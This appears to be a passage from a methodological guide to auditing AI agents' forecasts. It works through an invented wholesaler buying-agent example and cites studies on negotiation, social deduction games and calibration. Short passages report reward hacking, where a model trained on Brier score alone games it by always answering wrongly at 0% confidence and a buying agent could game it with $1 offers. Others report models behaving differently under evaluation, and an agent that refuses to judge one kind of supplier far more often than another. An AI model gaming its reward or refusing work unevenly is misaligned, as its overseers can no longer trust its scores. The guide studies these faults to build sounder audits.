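Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β and gave older observations gradually less weight. They tested the method with 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replaying each one while a simulated drone flew through the same space. The drone rejected any position with an estimated collision risk above 1%. They compared it with drones whose confidence was fixed at a high or low level.

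When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive version usually kept further from them and still reached its destination sooner than the other two. When people walked to an unknown goal, the adaptive version was several seconds faster and about as safe.

The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a driver who is also trying to predict the robot. The experiment also measured distance and travel time, not calibration. In the pedestrian example, 40% is a sensible warning, but the real chance of another crossing move might be 90%. Researchers are still developing the approach, for instance in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot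 Navigation* (2026).

A robot using this method also has to detect surprising behaviour early enough to respond. At 40 mph, a car travels about 59 feet a second, so a Zoox robotaxi's confidence in its prediction might drop too late for it to stop. In Tempe, the method wouldn't have been enough unless Uber had changed how its software tracked objects, because the software kept discarding the positions that showed Herzberg was crossing.

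## How to run an audit

An audit should end in a decision about what a system may do without supervision. The example used throughout this section is invented, including the company, its buying agent, the suppliers and all the numbers.

A wholesaler's buying agent negotiates orders of 1,000 crates. It ends each negotiation with a final offer of either $8.80 or $9.00 a crate, and every supplier accepts $9.00. If the supplier accepts $8.80, the company saves $200. If the supplier walks out, the company has to buy elsewhere at $9.80, paying $800 more than it would have at $9.00. The low offer saves money on average only if the chance of a walk-out is below 20%, where the expected saving (0.8 × $200) equals the expected loss (0.2 × $800). The company wants to know whether the agent can make this choice alone.

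### Choose the prediction and secure a true answer

For each order, the auditor asks the agent for the probability that the supplier will walk out if the final offer is $8.80. The right choice depends on this probability, and the auditor can score it against the supplier's reply. A broader question, such as whether the agent understands its suppliers, has no outcome to score the answer against.

The auditor then creates 200 simulated suppliers, half family firms and half large companies, and gives each one five orders. The software can copy any order and make the $8.80 offer on the copy, so every forecast gets an outcome even if the agent offers $9.00 on the original. With real suppliers, the auditor would see replies only to the low offers the agent chose to make, and the agent would mostly make those when it expected the supplier not to walk out.

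Zhang and colleagues built their simulated trading partner in a similar way. Its hidden traits and the history of offers determine the chance that it accepts, walks out or makes a counter-offer. A separate language model only puts the decision into words, so its phrasing can't change the price. In a third of the negotiations no price suits both sides, which tests whether an agent recognises that it should leave. The researchers also varied whether the partner's messages contained clues to its stance. All 13 language models captured about 1 to 6 percentage points less of the available gain when the clues were there. An auditor who used only uninformative messages would have missed this drop.

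Before the test, the auditor writes down the results the agent must achieve to pass. Otherwise it is too easy to choose a standard that the agent happens to meet.

### Ask for probabilities without disturbing the task

The auditor uses Karpov's method of asking questions on copies of the conversation. Just before each final offer, the auditor makes five copies, asks the questions in each, and averages the answers.

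Repeating the question matters because the answers can vary a lot. In a companion paper on the Mafia games, Karpov and two co-authors asked the same question five times at each of nine frozen points. Of the 90 pairs of answers from the same point, 42 disagreed, mostly during introductions and night actions. They also searched 113,794 messages that players had used to choose their moves and found no trace of the private questions.

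The auditor runs another 200 suppliers without the forecast questions. The agent makes the low offer in 590 of 1,000 orders, compared with 600 when the software asks for forecasts, so the questions don't seem to have changed its behaviour much.

### Score the forecasts against a baseline

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the averaged forecasts are always 5%, 25% or 60%.

| Forecast of a walk-out | Orders | Walk-outs | Actual rate |
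|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 132 | 22% |
| 25% | 300 | 108 | 36% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The average forecast is 16.5% and suppliers walk out 30% of the time, so the signed error is −13.5 percentage points. The calibration error is 0.021, the resolution is 0.014 and the base uncertainty is 0.21, which gives a Brier score of 0.217. The baseline is last year's walk-out rate, 28%, which the company knew before the test. Forecasting 28% for every order would have scored 0.210, slightly better than the agent.

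The auditor also checks whether the agent uses the evidence. Suppliers mentioned a rival buyer in 400 orders and walked out of 45% of them, compared with 20% of the other 600. The agent's average forecast was 17% when a supplier mentioned a rival and 16% when it didn't. Mentioning a rival should have raised the forecast by 25 points but raised it by only one, so the agent is dismissive of these statements. Forecasts based only on whether the supplier mentioned a rival could have achieved a Brier score of 0.195.

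Scoring early and late forecasts separately is also worthwhile. In the bargaining test by Zhang and colleagues, every leading language model's error about its partner's hidden traits stayed level or grew over ten rounds, even though the model had more evidence by then.

### Work out how certain the scores are

Forecasts about the same supplier aren't independent, so the auditor resamples whole suppliers and keeps all five orders for each one drawn. Karpov resampled whole games for the same reason.

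If errors about the same supplier have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 forecasts are equivalent to about 455 independent ones. The 95% interval for the signed error is then −17.6 to −9.4 points. Resampling individual orders would give −16.3 to −10.7, which is too narrow. Both intervals are below zero, so the agent clearly underestimates walk-outs. The baseline's Brier score is better by 0.007, but the interval for that difference is −0.010 to 0.023, so the agent may be no worse than the baseline. The audit doesn't show that the agent is better.

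This matters more in some experiments than in others. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), resampling whole groups of conversations made intervals about 1.5 times as wide. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, intervals widened by 11% to 27%. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a programming benchmark, tasks set in the same game world were almost uncorrelated, and grouping them changed no conclusion. Since the auditor can't know the correlation beforehand, resampling whole groups is the safer default.

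If two AI systems play each other, the resampled group has to include both, because each player's moves depend on the other's. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) resamples whole pairs for this reason.

Resampling also works poorly for rare events. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used only 20 items, and some resamples contained almost no variation in whether the language models gave harmful answers. This raised the p-value for one effect from 0.025 to 0.18, although 99.5% of the resamples gave an effect in the same direction.

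For the frequency of a rare event, the auditor can use a Wilson interval. If the event happens in a share p of n independent cases, the 95% interval is

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96**

For example, one of the 62 pieces that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite confidently captured in Joshi's chess games was the royal piece. For that rate, the formula gives a range of about 0.3% to 8.6%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −1.5% to 4.7%. This range includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is too low.

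The Wilson interval also works when the event never happens. None of the 200 simulated suppliers ended its relationship with the company for good, but the interval runs from 0% to 1.9%. The audit therefore can't rule out that the agent permanently drives away one supplier in a hundred.

### Change only the description, and count refusals

The auditor takes one message, in which a supplier reports a rival bid of $9.20, and runs it 400 times with the sender described as a family firm and 400 times as a large company. In each run, the agent estimates how likely the report is to be true. The auditor has programmed both kinds of supplier to tell the truth 80% of the time.

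The agent declines to judge the family firm in 40% of runs and the large company in 10%, a gap of 30 percentage points (95% interval 24 to 36). When it does make an estimate, the average is 0.80 for both, so an audit that dropped the refusals would have found no difference. Counting each refusal as 0.5, as in the urn experiment, gives an overall reliability of 0.68 for the family firm and 0.77 for the large company.

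An auditor who tries many descriptions should be wary of reporting only the largest gap. Chance alone usually produces a gap between the highest and lowest of ten averages. *Payoff scaling* deals with this by shuffling the labels among whole pairs of players and recalculating the gap. If shuffled labels often produce a gap as large as the real one, the labels may have had no effect.

### Compare forecasts with choices

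The agent's forecasts imply that it should make the low offer in the 600 orders with a 5% forecast and in none of the others. It makes the low offer in 570 of the 600 and in 30 of the other 400, all with a forecast of 25%. Its choices therefore fit its forecasts in 94% of the orders.

That figure needs its own baseline, because an agent that made 600 low offers regardless of its forecasts would still match them 52% of the time. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which scores language models at each decision in card and board games, reports agreement rates that could mislead without a baseline. In Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's moves, a Qwen model's moves fitted the correct beliefs 67% of the time, but chance would have given 62%. Its moves fitted its own stated beliefs 35% of the time, below the 41% expected by chance.

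The test also has to include situations where different beliefs call for different actions. Das, Dube and Tirapongprasert found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified a randomly playing opponent only 26% of the time, yet gave the best move an average probability of 87%. It could do this because defecting was both the best reply to that opponent and a safe choice for a player unsure which opponent it faced.

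The auditor can now estimate what each fault costs. When the agent forecasts a 5% walk-out rate, it expects the low offer to gain $150 per order. At the real rate of 22%, the offer loses $20 per order, or $11,400 over 570 orders. The 30 low offers made against the agent's own forecasts lose about $160 each, or $4,800 in total. Compared with always offering $9.00, the agent loses $16,200, mostly because its forecasts are wrong.

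### Did the beliefs cause the better result?

When a system with better information wins more often, the information may not be the reason. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested a belief tracker, a program that estimates the other players' roles and adds its estimates to a language model's prompt. Copies of DeepSeek's deepseek-chat played 1,080 games of Werewolf, each with three werewolves and six players on the good side.

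The tracker adjusts its estimates after each claim, vote or death, using only what that player can see. The size of the adjustment depends on the kind of evidence and how credible the speaker seems. Gao and colleagues set these weights by hand, so the resulting probabilities may not be calibrated.

The experiment compared 200 games played with the tracker to 200 played without it, paired by random seed. The good side won 78 games with the tracker and 41 without. In 58 of the 200 pairs, the good side won only with the tracker, and in 21 only without it. If the tracker made no difference, the two kinds of pair would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

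The difference between the two versions was almost certainly real, but Gao and colleagues don't attribute it to the content of the beliefs. One reason is that players chose the tracker's top recommendation only about 21% of the time. That low rate isn't conclusive, because the estimates could also have affected what players said or which suspects they considered.

Another reason is that the good side won 25.3% of games when only it had the tracker, but 31.3% when only the werewolves had it. If better beliefs simply helped whoever held them, the first figure should have been higher. However, the intervals for the two figures overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

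The comparison also had a design weakness. The version without the tracker kept a prompt written around beliefs, with the beliefs removed, which may have made it play worse than it would have with an ordinary prompt. The researchers propose two more versions to settle the question, one with a prompt that never mentions beliefs and one with shuffled beliefs. If the version with shuffled beliefs won as often as the one with real beliefs, the content of the beliefs couldn't be what helped.

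The paper's data also show why auditors should score only players who have to guess. Across all players, the tracker's top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time, but that includes werewolves, who already know their teammates. When only the good side had the tracker, the figure was 49.3%, compared with roughly 37.5% for picking one of the eight other players at random.

### Check the reasons as well as the answers

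A system may also predict the right answer for the wrong reason, which becomes a problem when circumstances change. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) tested this with a survey of 94 women in India. Each woman rated how likely she was to buy three sunscreens and explained why. Without seeing the ratings, language models sorted the explanations into seven topics, such as price and trust in the evidence, and marked each as a reason to buy, a reason not to buy or irrelevant.

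A statistical model predicted each woman's rating from her background, her sunscreen habits and the product, with an average error of 0.863 points on a five-point scale. Adding her reasons cut the error to 0.625. The reasons therefore contained useful information, though the women gave them after their ratings and may partly have been justifying their choices.

Pandey and Jajoo then had a GPT-5-family language model predict the reasons from the background information alone. They tested its answers on 30 difficult cases, using the same statistical model:

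| Reasons supplied | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Reasons shuffled between women and products | 1.853 |
| Reasons predicted by the language model | 2.276 |

The predicted reasons were worse than having no reasons. The language model often repeated the product's selling points even when a woman had rejected them. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulated answer might list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy. The 30 cases were chosen to be hard, so the error would probably be smaller on ordinary ones.

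The auditor asks the buying agent to give a reason with each forecast. Suppliers mentioned a rival buyer in 400 orders, and in 240 of these the agent predicted that the supplier would not walk out, giving as its reason that the supplier had nowhere else to sell. The fault to repair therefore appears to be that the agent neglects rival bids.

### Change the incentives midway

To test whether the agent allows for a change in incentives, the auditor makes two copies of each supplier's fifth order. In one copy, both sides know that the contract will continue, and in the other they know that this is the last order. The simulated suppliers walk out 30% of the time when the contract will continue and 50% of the time when the order is the last. The agent's average forecast rises only from 16% to 18%, so its signed error on last orders is −32 percentage points.

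Real changes of this kind can be large. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne's full paper on the nuclear crisis games, GPT-5.2's most extreme action in a game had a median of 175 points without a deadline and 900 with one, though the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without.

### Choose a repair

Instructions are the easiest fix to try, but they have the weakest record. In the urn experiment, warning GPT-5.6 Luna that reports might be inaccurate made it refuse more often. Cosentino and colleagues required negotiating agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20% and the deals were no more efficient. When Gao and colleagues told players more forcefully to follow the belief tracker, the share of choices that matched it rose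 only from 25% to 28%. The good side won 36% of 80 games instead of 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Better information helps some systems much more than others. Zhang and colleagues gave negotiating agents the correct probabilities for their partner's hidden traits. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best strategy the researchers could calculate, but revealing the actual traits closed all of it, so the remaining problem was deciding well under uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even from knowing the traits, so its problem was using the information it was given.

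Training on probabilities is better supported. It greatly reduced Qwen2.5-7B's forecasting error in hide-and-seek, though mainly when the prompt described the opponent. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that rewarding only correct answers during training can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves, because that reward treats a confident error and a cautious guess the same.

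Rewarding only the Brier score can fail even more badly. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen 2.5 3B had an almost perfect Brier score after such training, but its accuracy was zero. A system can achieve this by always giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. A reward that also counted correct answers kept accuracy at 63% on the same questions. A buying agent could exploit the score by offering $1 a crate and predicting with 100% confidence that the seller will walk out. Its reward should therefore include the money it saves.

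Training should also beat a simple correction applied to the forecasts afterwards. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing the two with the same data and computing power. In the example, the auditor can replace each forecast with the actual rate in its group, so that 5% becomes 22%, 25% becomes 36% and 60% stays the same. This fixes the calibration and cuts the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.196, but the resolution stays as low as before. Every forecast is now above the 20% threshold, so the agent never makes a low offer and the company could replace it with a fixed price of $9.00.

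Scored feedback is the best-supported way to correct unequal trust in different sources. Arnold and colleagues found that it nearly removed the racial gap in most of the configurations they tested, but only when the systems also learned whether each report was true. But scoring can also change whether a system answers. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of 120 first rounds when the prompt included the scoring rule. Without the rule, it refused 23% of first rounds for reporters described as Black and 7% for those described as white.

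In that experiment, each system received feedback about the same reporter it later judged. Feedback about some suppliers may not improve forecasts about others, so the auditor has to test this. The agent practises on 200 new suppliers. After each order, it learns its score and whether the supplier would have accepted $8.80, and keeps a record of both for later use.

### Retest on fresh cases

If the auditor tries several repairs on the same suppliers, the repair that scores best may do so by luck. The final test therefore uses another 200 suppliers and gives no feedback. It also includes a type of supplier not seen in practice, one who abandons an order to get a better price on the next.

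Prices should also be realistic. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with price data for 831 Amazon products. The language models ranked similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), but stronger models tended to do better than in the original test and weaker models tended to do worse.

The retest of the buying agent gives these forecasts:

| Forecast of a walk-out | Orders | Walk-outs | Actual rate |
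|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 35% | 300 | 114 | 38% |
| 70% | 200 | 136 | 68% |

The Brier score is 0.160 and the resolution has risen from 0.014 to 0.051. To check the cause, the auditor gives another copy of the agent the same practice record with the outcomes shuffled between orders. That copy learns how often suppliers leave overall but not which ones leave, and scores 0.209, about the same as the baseline. The improvement therefore came from how the record matches outcomes to orders.

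For each measure with an interval, the auditor requires the whole interval to meet the standard set before the first test:

| Measure | Standard | First test | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over baseline in Brier score | Above 0 | −0.007 (−0.023 to 0.010) | 0.051 (0.032 to 0.069) |
| Signed error, in points | Within 5 of zero | −13.5 (−17.6 to −9.4) | −0.5 (−4.2 to 3.2) |
| Gap in decline rates, in points | Below 10 | 30 (24 to 36) | 3 (−1 to 7) |
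| Choices that fit the forecasts | At least 90% | 94% | 96% |
| Signed error on last orders, in points | Within 10 of zero | −32 (−39 to −25) | −19 (−25 to −13) |

The repaired agent makes 480 low offers at a forecast of 10%, which gain $100 each on average, and 20 at a forecast of 35%, which lose $180 each. It saves $44,400 over 1,000 orders, compared with a loss of $16,200 before the repair. But it still greatly underestimates how often suppliers walk out when they have no future orders to protect.

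The auditor decides that the agent may choose the final offer while a contract is continuing, but a person must choose it on the last order. Because the suppliers in the test were programs, the company starts with a supervised trial on real suppliers. In a random tenth of the trial orders, the agent must offer $8.80 regardless of its forecast, so that the company also learns how suppliers respond to that offer when the agent expects them to walk out.
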